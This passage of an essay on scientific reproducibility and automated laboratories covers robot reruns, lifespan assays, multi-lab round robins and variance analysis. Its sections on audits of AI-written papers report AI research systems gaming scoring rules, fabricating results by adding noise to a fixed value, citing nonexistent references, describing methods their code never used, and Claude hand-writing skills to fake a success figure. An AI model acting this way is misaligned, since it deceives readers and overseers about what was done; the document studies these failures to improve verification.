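The figure of 14 also isn't a strict upper limit, because the false-positive rate was not exactly 5 per cent. The published p-values match the probability of one exact split between rises and falls. For caffeic acid and the gene p53, for example, the p-value is 0.044, which is the probability of exactly eight rises in ten replicates. A standard sign test would add the probabilities of nine and ten rises, giving 0.055, then double the total because eight or more falls would also have counted. Under the published rule, about 11 per cent of ineffective drugs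 would pass with ten replicates, but under 2 per cent would pass with seven. Even at 11 per cent in every test, chance would produce only about 27 passes.

Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the 43 passes. If each statement had four tests at the 5 per cent significance level, and every real change passed, about 36 of the 43 would be real changes and about 7 would have passed by chance.

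The results are much weaker evidence that the papers were right. For 21 statements, the change matched the direction in the literature, but for at least 13 others, there was a significant change in the opposite direction to the one human readers found in the paper. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this favourable about one time in ten. Some of the opposite results may reflect real differences between types of cell. But one paper had reported that the compound resveratrol raised expression of the gene PTEN in MCF7 cells, and Eve found that it lowered expression in the same cells and in MDA-MB-231 cells.

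Agreement between the two teams is also less reassuring than agreement between two laboratories, because both teams worked in the same laboratory with the same robot and the same control gene, GusB. If a drug raised the expression of GusB, the expression of any gene the drug did not affect would appear to fall, and both teams would see the same false decrease. The limit on what a single setup can show therefore applies here too.

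### A stable result about a different claim

Both teams found a significant change in both cell lines for only two statements. One was the fall in CCND1 after SAHA, which matched the literature. The other was a claim, extracted by the text-mining software, that the chemotherapy drug etoposide raises expression of p53, a gene that helps to suppress tumours. Both teams found that p53 expression fell in both cell lines.

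When people read the source paper, they found that it was about a splice variant of p53, one of the forms of RNA that cells can make from a single gene by joining its RNA pieces in different ways. One variant may become more common while the gene's total RNA falls, so the paper's claim and the robot's result could both be right, even though the reruns alone look like a clear refutation. More repeats would have made the fall more certain without revealing that Eve was testing a different claim.

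Text-mining errors could also hide a successful reproduction. The software recorded that the breast-cancer drug fulvestrant lowers expression of the gene ERBB3, but the paper had reported a rise, and Eve measured one too. Without a human reader, the result would have counted as a contradiction.

In two other cases, the software extracted claims that silibinin, a plant compound, lowers the expression of the genes PTEN and uPA. Human readers could not find either claim in the papers, yet the expression of both genes fell significantly in Eve's experiments. Roper and colleagues describe these results as serendipitous discoveries, which they may be, but they also show that a rerun can support a claim the cited paper never made.

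Roper and colleagues estimate that testing all the extracted statements would take five years and cost about $10 million, or $278 per statement. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology spent $52,574 per completed paper, though that paid for repeating a paper's main experiments and corresponding with its authors. Roper and colleagues suggest that their budget could also pay for experts to check each statement before the robot tests it, and the etoposide result is a good reason to do so.

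### An assay that hid a drug's effect

Research on ageing allows a more direct comparison between automated and manual experiments. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* lives only two to three weeks, so scientists use it to look for chemicals that extend life. In the manual assay, researchers check the worms under a microscope and record the deaths. In the automated version, a document scanner photographs plates of worms about once an hour, and software records a worm as dead when it stops moving between images. People then review the software's decisions.

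Banse, Lucanic and colleagues (2019), in *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species reveals assay-specific effects*, compared automated lifespan assays with manual ones. Three laboratories used automated scanners on 22 strains from three species, and some experiments also tested chemicals. The full comparison covered 31,983 worms from the automated assays and 71,252 from earlier manual ones.

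The methods mostly agreed on which strains lived longest. Worms on the scanners lived about 14 per cent less on average, possibly because they were often exposed to bright light. The loss varied between species, and an uneven loss can change the order of the strains. The typical median lifespan fell from 19.5 to 16.8 days in *C. elegans* and from 22.8 to 18.0 days in *C. tropicalis*, so the gap between these species shrank from 3.3 days to 1.2.

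Most of the chemicals that extended the worms' lives in the manual assays also did so on the scanners. An exception was thioflavin T, a dye that had worked very reliably in the manual assays. Banse and colleagues found that it is sensitive to light. When they fitted the scanners with a filter that blocked violet and blue light, the benefit returned. The filter also slowed each scan, so they halved the number of scans. The comparison therefore does not fully separate the effect of the light's colour from the effect of total exposure.

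The researchers never found out why another chemical, α-ketoglutarate, gave different results in the two assays. The assays differed in plate changes as well as light. In the manual assay, researchers kept moving the worms to freshly treated plates, but on the scanners the worms stayed on the same plate after the fifth day of adulthood.

The automated assay was more consistent between trials in the same laboratory, with differences between trials making up 2.5 per cent of the variation in lifespan, compared with 9.3 per cent in the manual assay. But a robot that used only unfiltered scanners would probably have rejected thioflavin T every time. Banse and colleagues noticed the problem because they had manual results for comparison. An AI system testing a new compound would have no such results, so it would need a second assay to discover that the first was hiding the effect.

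### When the rerun is nearly exact

Computational experiments are much easier to repeat because they don't involve cells or worms, which vary. A program run with the same code, data, software and random seeds will usually give the same result. A mismatch therefore suggests that something has changed or that someone misreported the number. But a match is weak evidence that the number is right, since a rerun also reproduces any fault in the code.

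Suppose a program calculates how much compound X reduces the number of cells. The untreated wells contain an average of 100,000 cells. The treated wells contain 98,000, 102,000, 100,000 and 0. The last well is empty because the robot failed to put any cells into it. The program should leave that well out of the average, but it includes it.

| Analysis | Average of the treated wells | Reported reduction |
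|---|---|---|
| Original program | 75,000 | 25% |
| Same program, run again | 75,000 | 25% |
| Corrected program, which skips the empty well | 100,000 | 0% |

If a blocked nozzle leaves the same position empty on every plate, even new experiments will show a reduction of about 25 per cent. Someone could find the fault by looking at the individual wells, or by running the experiment with plain solvent in place of compound X. With solvent alone, the program should report no reduction, but it would again report about 25 per cent.

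A new program written to check a published result can be wrong and still count as a success if its output happens to land near the reported figure. An agent that reproduces a paper usually has only that figure as its target. Ding and colleagues compare this task with the tests that developers use to evaluate AI coding agents, in which people write hidden checks beforehand to reject solutions that look plausible but are wrong.

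### Google's audit of AI-written papers

An audit can check more than whether a number comes out the same. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe Chain-of-Evidence, an audit they developed at Google. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) explains the principle behind it, which is that every claim must have a recorded chain of evidence and that the evidence must support the claim.

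The audit makes four checks:

- **Score:** It runs the submitted code on the task's official scoring program and compares the result with the score in the paper. The difference must be no more than 1 per cent, or three standard deviations if the score varies more than that between runs.
- **Task rules:** Language models look for code that breaks the rules, for example by storing the answers to known test cases. The majority verdict counts.
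- **References:** The audit looks up each reference in scholarly databases.
- **Method:** Language models compare the paper's description of the method with the code, and again the majority verdict counts.

Meng and colleagues gave five AI research systems the same five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of sending data between cloud servers. Each system attempted each problem three times, which produced 75 papers. The score check left out one problem because its scores depended on hardware speed.

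| System | Score reproduced | Code broke the task rules | References that don't exist | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

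DeepScientist shows most clearly why reproducing a score is not enough to verify a paper. Reruns almost always reproduced its scores, but two-thirds of its papers described a method that the code did not use. A reader who trusted such a paper would credit a good score to the wrong method. Google's ScientistOne had one paper with the same fault. The paper described a solver that used a language model to guide its search, but the code was a fixed procedure that never called a language model.

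Some scores failed to reproduce for reasons that had little to do with the paper's claim. Several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because helper files were missing from the submission, and the scores of others varied by 2 to 3 per cent because they did not fix the random seed. Failures from AI Scientist-v2 were often more serious. In one paper, it reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted program had scored 22.79. The higher score came from a different version of the program that the system had made to test the effect of removing one component.

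A program that cheats can also reproduce its score exactly. One task was to arrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of the text it had already processed. AI-Researcher produced a program that moved values between columns within each row, which ruined the table but improved the score, and would do so on every rerun. DeepScientist produced a program that used the same trick, but only two of the five language-model judges flagged it, so the audit recorded no violation.

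That miss matters because people checked the violations, failed scores and missing references that the audit flagged, and a sample of the method verdicts. Checking flagged cases removes false alarms but does not show how many faults the audit missed. Google's researchers designed the audit and also built ScientistOne to meet the same standard, so ScientistOne's lead needs independent confirmation. Meng and colleagues had to adapt AI Scientist-v2 heavily for the test, which partly explains its results, and they advise against comparing it with the other systems on task rules or method.

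### Invented results that survive a rerun

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe a tool that checks the individual numbers in AI-generated papers. An AI coding agent extracts each numerical result and figure label, then reads the code to see whether it could have produced them. If the agent can't tell from reading the code, it runs it. FabScore counts a claim as fabricated if the paper conflicts with the code, the data or the results, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

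Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 6,978 claims from 144 papers. It verified 50 per cent of the claims, classed 21.2 per cent as fabricated and could not verify the other 28.8 per cent. For most of the fabricated claims, the code did not carry out the experiment the paper described.

One of these papers reported a success rate of 85.5 per cent, with a spread of 4.5 points, where success meant reaching the goal of a task within a limited number of steps. But the code produced the rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, rather than calculating it from attempts at the task. Anyone who reran the code would get a figure close to 85 per cent, and a new random seed would produce the small variation that people expect from a real experiment.

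Only about 21 of the 1,479 fabricated claims were labeled as reporting values that conflict with a new run of the code. About 177 conflicted with the system's own stored records, which an agent can check without running anything. FabScore labels each claim by the earliest fault it finds, so some of the other claims might also have failed a rerun. Even so, reading the code seems to have exposed many faults that comparing outputs would have missed.

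Six AI researchers checked the fabrications that FabScore found in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6 per cent. They did not look for fabrications that it had missed. Chen and colleagues also tried a different coding agent on the same 30 papers, and the researchers confirmed 270 of the 337 fabrications it reported. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, the more precise agent missed at least 128 fabrications, almost half of those known to exist. The overall figure of 21.2 per cent comes from that agent, so it may be too low.

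AI reviewers that mostly relied on the text did much worse. Chen and colleagues looked at papers from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI as the main author. FabScore found 1,027 fabrications in 38 of these papers. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of these fabrications (13.8 per cent). The reviewers usually noticed contradictions within a paper but rarely noticed mismatches between the paper and its code.

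### Scoring a replication when a match is not enough

A system rewarded for matching a published figure has an incentive to fake the match. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, try to avoid this with Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, an AI agent receives a paper with one results figure removed. The agent has an hour and a share of one graphics processor to repeat the experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary, and draw the figure.

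An AI judge then examines the agent's code, its record of work and the original figure, and can run the code again. It gives a mark between 0 and 1 for each of five things:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat

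The reward is the average of the five marks, so resemblance to the original figure counts for only a fifth of it. A faked figure should also lose marks for the experiment and for cheating. A separate language model writes a detailed rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, so that the rubric focuses on the claim rather than details such as the range of an axis.

The agents' attempts show why the judge has to check more than the figure. One task came from a paper on Voyager, an AI agent that collects skills while exploring and then applies them to new crafting problems. In its best attempt, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the skill library by hand, including skills that solved the target problems. It could then draw a figure showing success, but it had not tested whether an agent can learn such skills by exploring.

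The judge is far from a perfect substitute for an expert. Falck and colleagues asked people with research experience to rank several attempts at the same task, and measured agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (identical order). If there are no ties, these figures correspond to the following shares of pairs in the same order, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Rankings compared | Agreement | Pairs in the same order |
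|---|---|---|
| Judge and human | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| Judge and a second run of the same judge | 0.66 | 83% |

The judge's repeated verdicts agreed with each other far more often than they agreed with people's. Falck and colleagues average several of its scores in training, but averaging won't remove a mistaken preference that appears every time. These tasks were hard to judge, because Falck and colleagues chose those on which the rubric judge and a simpler version disagreed most.

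In another test, human experts compared attempts by Faraday, an agent that Falck and colleagues had trained on Replica, with attempts by Claude and by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The judge had clearly favoured Faraday's attempt in all 41 comparisons. The experts ranked Faraday first in 29 of them (71 per cent), compared with about a third expected by chance. The judge's strong preferences are therefore informative, but the experts did not fully share them in the other 12 comparisons.

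### Running the code behind 936 papers

AI agents have also checked one another's work on a much larger scale. Times Higher Education reports on a 2026 study in which 936 agents, working for human-run laboratories, produced 936 papers in 12 weeks on computational topics such as how to train language models. Humans chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. The agents criticised each other's work and often publicly retracted their own mistakes.

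Reviews based only on the text often missed errors in the code. In the last week, one laboratory set up a journal whose reviews included running the code and checking the data, and these caught flaws that text-only AI reviews had missed. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that when agents tested important review comments by rerunning code and comparing data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. It is unclear from the wording whether the reversed conclusions came from the papers or from the reviews. Either way, someone who relied on the text would have reached the wrong conclusion in about half of these cases. This is not an error rate for all 936 papers, because the 156 cases were ones in which a reviewer had raised something important.

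The study also reports that the agents' papers scored higher than recent human preprints for experimental rigour. But Times Higher Education describes the ratings of novelty and significance as text-based scores from language models. If the rigour scores were also based on reading the text, they are weak evidence, because reviewers reading that way overlooked the errors in the code. The study has not been peer reviewed, and the laboratories themselves reported how much humans had intervened.

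Agents can also write the tests that decide whether a claim passes. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) evaluates one such system, ARATest, which is meant for research that agents write, maintain and review. The paper warns that a passing verdict does not certify a claim. AI reviewers, not human experts, checked the statements of what each test should show. The only findings that humans reviewed were two errors found by the system, which the original papers' authors confirmed. Nobody has yet shown that the tests behind the passing verdicts would satisfy an independent expert.

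## The same experiment in several laboratories

Eve's two teams worked in one laboratory, so their agreement could not show whether other laboratories would get the same results. Researchers can test this with a round robin, in which several laboratories run the same experiment to an agreed protocol. If the results differ, the laboratories can look for the condition that caused the difference.

### Four laboratories and one catalyst

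*For AI to drive science discoveries, highly reproducible data is key* (Zandonella, 2026) describes a round-robin study published in *Nature Catalysis* in July 2026. Selin Bac, Adam Hoffman and colleagues wanted reliable data for training AI models that predict how well catalysts perform. Groups at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, Stanford University, Pennsylvania State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara used a protocol they had agreed beforehand to test the same rhodium catalyst, which turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, a first step towards making fuel.

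The four groups got different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product. They reviewed their methods and found a handful of causes. One of the biggest was how hard they shook or stirred the mixture, which is the kind of detail the National Academies say written methods leave out. Further standardization made the results more consistent, though Zandonella doesn't give figures. If an AI model had been trained on one group's data, nothing in that data would have shown that its predictions depended on the mixing.

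*Toward Standardization in CO2 Electrolysis* (Hursán, Pellumbi and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a separate round robin on cells that use an electric current to make carbon monoxide from carbon dioxide. Six European laboratories received cells from one manufacturer and parts from common suppliers. They measured the voltage each cell needed and tightened the protocol after each round.

| Round | Laboratories taking part | Results compared | Gap between laboratories at the highest current | Gap within one laboratory |
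|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Best run from each | 0.70 V | Not assessed |
| 2 | 3 | Average of repeated runs | 1.01 V | 0.75 V |
| 3 | 4 | Average of repeated runs | 0.37 V | 0.14 V |

Round 1 compared only the best runs, so the rise in round 2 does not mean that the stricter protocol made things worse. Between rounds 2 and 3, the laboratories changed only the sequence of currents. They held each small increase for five minutes instead of 30 seconds, which removed most of the earlier voltage spikes. This suggests that raising the current too fast had caused much of the disagreement, although the laboratories had also had more practice by then.

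The evidence about heating is weaker. In round 1, laboratories that warmed the cell with heated liquid recorded lower voltages than those that put it in an oven. Hursán and colleagues conclude that the heating method matters, which is plausible because the temperature inside a cell can differ from the heater's setting. But the laboratories also differed in other ways, such as gasket thickness, and none changed only the heating method. In round 3 the voltage gap between the two methods shrank, even though the protocol still let each laboratory choose how to heat its cell.

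How well laboratories seem to agree also depends on the measure. In round 1, one laboratory produced 70 times as much carbon monoxide as hydrogen, and another produced 18 times as much. The two laboratories differed much less in the share of current that went into making carbon monoxide, which was about 99 per cent in the first and about 94 per cent in the second.

### Five centres and one drug test

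*A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019) traced causes more directly, using an experiment much like the one on compound X. Five research centres in a US National Institutes of Health programme measured how eight drugs affected the growth of MCF 10A cells, a non-cancerous breast cell line. All five received identical cells, drugs and growth supplements, and a detailed protocol. They were to treat the cells for three days and then, preferably, count the living ones under a microscope.

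The centres scored each dose by its effect on the cells' growth rate. A score of 1 means the cells grew as fast as untreated ones, 0 means their number stayed the same, and a negative score means their number fell. A drug's potency is the dose that brings the score down to 0.5.

The centres' first potency figures differed by up to 200-fold, for example the difference between a dose of 5 nanomolar and one of 1,000 nanomolar. But repeats within a single centre agreed well, even when three different scientists did the work.

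Niepel and colleagues hoped to find the causes by comparing the centres, but they found that "most examples of irreproducibility are themselves irreproducible", which made individual outlying results hard to trace. They therefore moved the investigation to one centre, where researchers could change one part of the assay at a time.

They began with the counting method. One of the five centres had replaced microscope counts with CellTiter-Glo, a kit for the same kind of ATP assay as in the compound X example. When the researchers ran both methods, the score at each drug's greatest effect differed by 0.61 for etoposide, 0.57 for palbociclib, 0.24 for alpelisib and 0.03 for neratinib, on a scale from −1 to 1. A laboratory that tested the kit on neratinib alone would have wrongly concluded that it could replace counting for the other drugs. The two methods probably gave different scores because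 some drugs change how much ATP each living cell contains.

Image software caused a disagreement about whether two drugs kill cells. At high doses of dasatinib and neratinib, the investigating centre got negative scores, but another centre that also used microscopes consistently got scores above zero. The software had counted dead cells as living and counted some cells with several nuclei more than once. The researchers recreated the disagreement in a single laboratory by switching the software, and they could see the miscounts in the images.

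A well's position on the plate also mattered, because cells grew unevenly across each plate, often in patterns that differed between batches of plates. If a robot always puts the highest dose in the same column, slow growth in that column looks like an effect of the drug. Assigning doses to wells at random turns this systematic error into random error.

The time of measurement affected some drugs' scores far more than others. The researchers counted cells every two hours and found that etoposide's score barely changed over 50 hours, while neratinib's varied between 0 and 1. Reading a plate late could therefore change neratinib's result without affecting etoposide's.

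When Niepel and colleagues tested MCF 10A cell stocks from several laboratories, the drug responses varied less than they had when different centres tested the same stock. Laboratories have grown these cells for many years and their stocks now differ genetically, so the researchers had expected genetic drift to be an important cause of the variation between centres.

These experiments are much better evidence of causes than a comparison of the five centres, which differed in many ways at once. If the disagreement reappears when one laboratory changes only the image software, the software can cause it, which a variance share assigned to "centre" could not have shown. The experiments do not measure how much each cause contributed to the 200-fold gap, because some of the original outlying results remained unexplained.

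Two years later, an experienced scientist and a newcomer repeated the measurements at the investigating centre, with new batches of plates, serum and other supplies. The experienced scientist's results varied no more than before. For 90 per cent of the newcomer's potency figures, the standard error was within about 1.5-fold. When the other centres repeated their measurements, the corresponding figure across centres was about 2.5-fold. That is a large improvement, though it isn't directly comparable with the 200-fold gap, which was the largest difference rather than a standard error. The largest identifiable source of the remaining error was one centre's continued use of the ATP kit. Niepel and colleagues estimate that making such assays reproducible adds about 20 per cent to the cost of a large study.

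### Mice in three cities

Living animals are harder to standardize than cells. John Crabbe, Doug Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek tested eight genetic types of mice in Portland, Edmonton and Albany, and reported the results in *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999). According to Crabbe's *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior* (2004), they tried to make the three sites alike by using identical apparatus, test protocols, bedding and light cycles, and by setting up their breeding pairs on the same day. They then tested 379 mice on activity, anxiety, balance, learning, response to cocaine and preference for alcohol.

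Genetic type had the largest effect on almost every measure, and the pattern of alcohol preference was nearly identical at all three sites. The site had the next largest effect. Mice in Edmonton, for example, seemed less anxious than those elsewhere.

An effect of this kind doesn't distort a comparison between strains if it shifts all the mice equally. More seriously, the difference between strains depended on the site on some tests. Macrì, Pasquali and colleagues (2007), in *Moderate Neonatal Stress Decreases Within-Group Variation in Behavioral, Immune and HPA Responses*, cite the results for mice that lacked the gene for a serotonin receptor. In one maze, these mice were more active than normal mice in Portland, tended to be less active in Albany, and did not differ from them in Edmonton. A scientist at any one site could have repeated the experiment, got the same answer and drawn the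 wrong general conclusion about the gene.

Nobody identified the cause of these differences. Crabbe suspects the experimenters, who were different at each site, but the study could not separate their effect from that of other factors that varied, such as the air and the building. The researchers did test one popular explanation for unusual results, the stress of shipping mice from a supplier, by comparing shipped mice with mice bred on site. They found almost no difference.

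Some results hold up with far less standardization. Crabbe and Wahlsten compared their 2002 measurements with older studies of the same strains. Strain differences in general activity correlated at about 0.95 with those found in 1953 and 1968, although the equipment and procedures had changed. For one anxiety test, the correlation with a 1993 study was only about 0.6. The agreement on activity is strong evidence because the laboratories had so little in common.

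### The case against strict standardization

Scientists usually standardize animal experiments because similar animals in similar conditions give less scattered results within a laboratory, so an experiment can detect an effect with fewer animals. They also expect standardization to make results agree across laboratories. Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011) challenge that expectation in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*. Each laboratory has its own staff, rooms and routines, so strict standardization makes conditions uniform within each laboratory but leaves them different between laboratories.

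Suppose that one strain of mouse scores 5 points higher than another on average across all laboratories, but that the difference in any one laboratory is typically 4 points above or below that average. A well-standardized experiment might measure the local difference with a standard error of about 1 point. In a laboratory where the local difference is 9, the estimate would be roughly 9 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 11. That interval is right for this laboratory but excludes the general average of 5. Stricter standardization or more mice would only narrow the interval around the local difference.

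Richter and colleagues propose deliberately varying some conditions within each experiment, for example by using mice of different ages in different cages. An effect that still appears is more likely to hold elsewhere. The variation also increases scatter, which makes small effects harder to detect unless the analysis accounts for the conditions that varied.

Macrì and colleagues take the opposite approach, trying to make the animals more alike. They gave mothers a low dose of a stress hormone in their drinking water, and the adult offspring varied less on several measures, by an average of 44 per cent. This could reduce the number of mice an experiment needs. But it does not answer the objection about standardization, because reducing variation within one laboratory does not show that others will find the same effect.

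### A test in six laboratories

In earlier work, Richter and colleagues ran four repeats of a mouse experiment and found that varying just two conditions made the results almost perfectly reproducible. They then tested the idea in six laboratories in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Each laboratory compared 32 female mice from each of two common strains, C57BL/6 and DBA/2, on 29 measures from five behavioural tests.

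Every laboratory ran the experiment in two ways, with half of the mice in each:

- In the standardized design, all the mice were 12 weeks old and had nesting material in their cages.
- In the varied design, the mice were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or climbing structures, giving four combinations of age and cage.

Richter and colleagues used a ratio that should be about 1 if the difference between strains varies across laboratories only by chance, and larger if it varies more. The ratios were lower in the varied design, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. When the analysis also accounted for where the cages stood in the rack, the p-value rose to 0.076. The ratios were well above 1 in both designs. Even in the varied design, DBA/2 mice explored an unfamiliar object for much longer than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen, but for less time in Zürich.

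Averaging the published ratios by test makes the improvement look less general:

| Measures | Average ratio, standardized design | Average ratio, varied design |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar-object test (10 measures) | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| The other four tests (19 measures) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| All 29 measures | 6.3 | 4.8 |

All of the average improvement came from the unfamiliar-object test. Several of that test's measures overlap, such as the time a mouse spent in a small zone around the object and in a larger one, so the 29 measures provide less evidence than 29 independent ones would. A breakdown made after seeing the results can't establish that variation helps only in this test, but it does weaken the claim that it helps in general.

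Richter and colleagues call their findings somewhat ambiguous but still favour deliberate variation. They suggest that varying age and cage contents did not change the animals' behaviour enough to match the range of conditions across six laboratories. They may be right, but almost any weak result could be explained this way, so the explanation needs to be tested with stronger variations chosen in advance. Richter and colleagues propose varying the time of day, noise or lighting during the tests.

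Researchers can also vary the experimenter within each laboratory. In *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, four experimenters in each laboratory each ran a full experiment on two strains of mice. This design lets researchers check within a single laboratory whether the difference between strains depends on who does the testing. That was not possible in Crabbe's study, where the experimenter and the site changed together.

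### Why identical robots agree

A company could put the same model of robot in many laboratories, with the same software and supplies. This would remove many of the differences that caused disagreement in these studies, so the laboratories would probably agree much more often. Some of the extra agreement would come from better control of the experiment, and some from shared errors.

The drug-response study contains an example of a shared error. Niepel and colleagues found that dasatinib's effect appeared to level off when the doses stopped at 1 micromolar, but higher doses showed that the drug was killing cells. The choice of doses can therefore give the wrong value for a drug's greatest effect. Because all the centres used the same doses, this choice did not contribute to their disagreement, and comparing their results could not have exposed the error.

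The image software could easily have caused another shared error. Niepel and colleagues say that, in retrospect, all the centres should have processed their images in the same way. But if they had all used the faulty software, they would have wrongly agreed that high doses of dasatinib and neratinib did not reduce the number of living cells. They noticed the fault because one centre's results were different.

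Suppose that ten laboratories measure the same effect and average their results. Each has a systematic error with a typical size of 10 points, and random error is small enough to ignore. If *f* is the fraction of the error's variance (the square of its typical size) that all ten laboratories share, then:

- typical spread between laboratories = 10 × √(1 − *f*)
- typical error of their average = 10 × √(*f* + (1 − *f*)/10)

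| Fraction shared (*f*) | Typical spread between laboratories (points) | Typical error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 |

As the laboratories share more of their error, their results agree more closely but their average becomes less accurate. Someone who judged the result by the spread would be most confident when the average was least accurate. In terms of probability, the ten laboratories come closer to being a single setup, so their agreement is limited by the same ceiling of 1/*s*.

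In the table, standardization leaves the size of each laboratory's error unchanged, but a good robot could reduce it. If ten identical robots all had the same error of 3 points, their average would also be off by 3 points, slightly better than the 3.2 points expected from ten independent laboratories with errors of 10 points each. Standardization can therefore improve accuracy as well as agreement, but the robots' agreement alone would not show how large their shared error was.

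Crabbe warned that if every laboratory adopted the same standard conditions, all of them could miss a real effect that does not appear under those conditions, and could waste time on an effect that appears only under them. Drug tests have the same problem. According to the protocol used by Niepel and colleagues, if a laboratory always crowds its wells so that cells hardly grow, the cells may reproducibly seem resistant to a drug. That result would not represent how the drug acts on dividing cells. If a network of identical robots were set up this way, every site could reject a useful drug.

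A laboratory looking for the cause of a disagreement should keep everything constant except the factor it is testing, as the drug-response researchers did. Once the assay works, the robots can vary conditions that should not matter if the claim is true. Software can assign these variations at random and record them, which is much easier than asking several groups of people to change their habits.

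For compound X, each robot could test all four combinations of two batches of the compound and two cell densities, much as the mouse study combined ages and cages. If light output fell by about 25 per cent in all four, a single bad batch or an unusual cell density probably wouldn't explain the drop. If it fell with only one batch, that batch should be tested for impurities. All four combinations would still rely on the luciferase assay, which could itself be causing the drop, so some of the robots should count the cells directly.

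## Why accounting for variation is not explaining it

The drug-response researchers found causes of disagreement by running new experiments in which they changed one part of the assay at a time. A laboratory that logs its runs can use statistical software to estimate, from its existing records, how much of the spread in outcomes is associated with the operator, the reagent batch or the room temperature. But an input can have a large share of the variance without being the cause that needs fixing, and a real cause can have a share of zero.

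### How to calculate a variance share

Variance measures how widely results scatter. It is the average of their squared distances from the mean. For an outcome *Y* and a recorded input *X*,

variance share of *X* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*)

E[*Y* | *X*] is the mean outcome among runs with a particular value of *X*. The share is the variance of those means divided by the variance of all the outcomes. It is 0 if the mean outcome is the same at every value of *X*, and 1 if *X* determines the outcome completely.

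Suppose operators A and B run the same chemical reaction equally often. A's runs yield 40 grams on average and B's yield 60 grams. Each operator's yields have a standard deviation of 5 grams.

- The overall mean is 50 grams, so each operator's mean lies 10 grams from it, and the variance of the means is 10² = 100.
- The variance within each operator's runs is 5² = 25.
- The total variance is 125, so the operator's share is 100/125, or 80 per cent.

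Analysis of variance (ANOVA) makes this calculation from observed results and tests whether group means differ by more than chance would produce. The simplest estimate of the share is too high when groups are small. If ten operators did two runs each and none of them had any effect, chance differences between their means would still give "operator" an average share of 9/19, or about 47 per cent. Variance-components models correct for this by estimating how much the underlying means differ after allowing for noise in the observed means.

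Engineers who study computer models call this same ratio the first-order sensitivity index, or Sobol index. They choose the inputs for every simulated run, so they can vary each one independently of the others, whereas inputs in a laboratory's records often change together.

### The cause behind the operator

In the example, the log leaves out the stirring speed. A sets the stirrer to 300 revolutions per minute (rpm) and B sets it to 600. The yield depends on nothing else:

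yield = 20 + speed/15 + random error

If both operators stir at 450 rpm, both average 50 grams and the operator's share falls to zero. The 80 per cent was a correct description of the records. But a manager who responded by retraining A in pipetting would have gained nothing. (Mixing was one of the biggest causes of disagreement in the real catalyst study.)

The share also depends on which speeds the operators happened to use and how many runs each of them did:

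| Runs in the log | Variance of the operators' means | Total variance | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 600 rpm, equal numbers of runs | 100 | 125 | 80% |
| 300 and 600 rpm, A does 90% of the runs | 36 | 61 | 59% |
| 400 and 500 rpm, equal numbers of runs | 11.1 | 36.1 | 31% |
| Both at 450 rpm | 0 | 25 | 0% |

The chemistry is the same in every row, with each extra 15 rpm adding 1 gram. The share of variation accounted for still changes from row to row, so it does not measure the strength of a cause.

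Logging the speed would help, because someone might then suspect it. But as long as A always stirs at 300 rpm and B at 600, speed and operator each account for 80 per cent of the variation, and together they still account for 80 per cent. No statistical method can separate them using these records alone. Autonomous laboratories can easily produce records like this. If the software raises the dose of a drug week by week while the robots finish one batch of reagent and open another, any trend in the results will correlate with both the dose and the batch.

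### Inputs that matter only in combination

Now suppose the laboratory uses two catalysts, P and Q, at two temperatures, with equal numbers of runs for each combination. The average yields in grams are:

| | 40 °C | 60 °C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst P | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Catalyst Q | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The average is 50 grams for each catalyst and each temperature, so neither input alone accounts for any of the variance. With the same random error as before, the two inputs together account for 80 per cent of it. Someone who screened the log one input at a time would discard both inputs.

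Sensitivity analysis also gives a total index, which includes an input's effects in combination with others. For the catalyst, this is how far explained variance falls when the analyst leaves the catalyst out of the model, here from 80 per cent to zero. Temperature also has a total index of 80 per cent, so total indices can add up to more than 100 per cent. The analyst can use them to detect a combined effect only if the log contains enough of the combinations. A laboratory that had always used P at 60 °C and Q at 40 °C would get 60 grams every time, apart from random error, and would see no sign that catalyst or temperature mattered.

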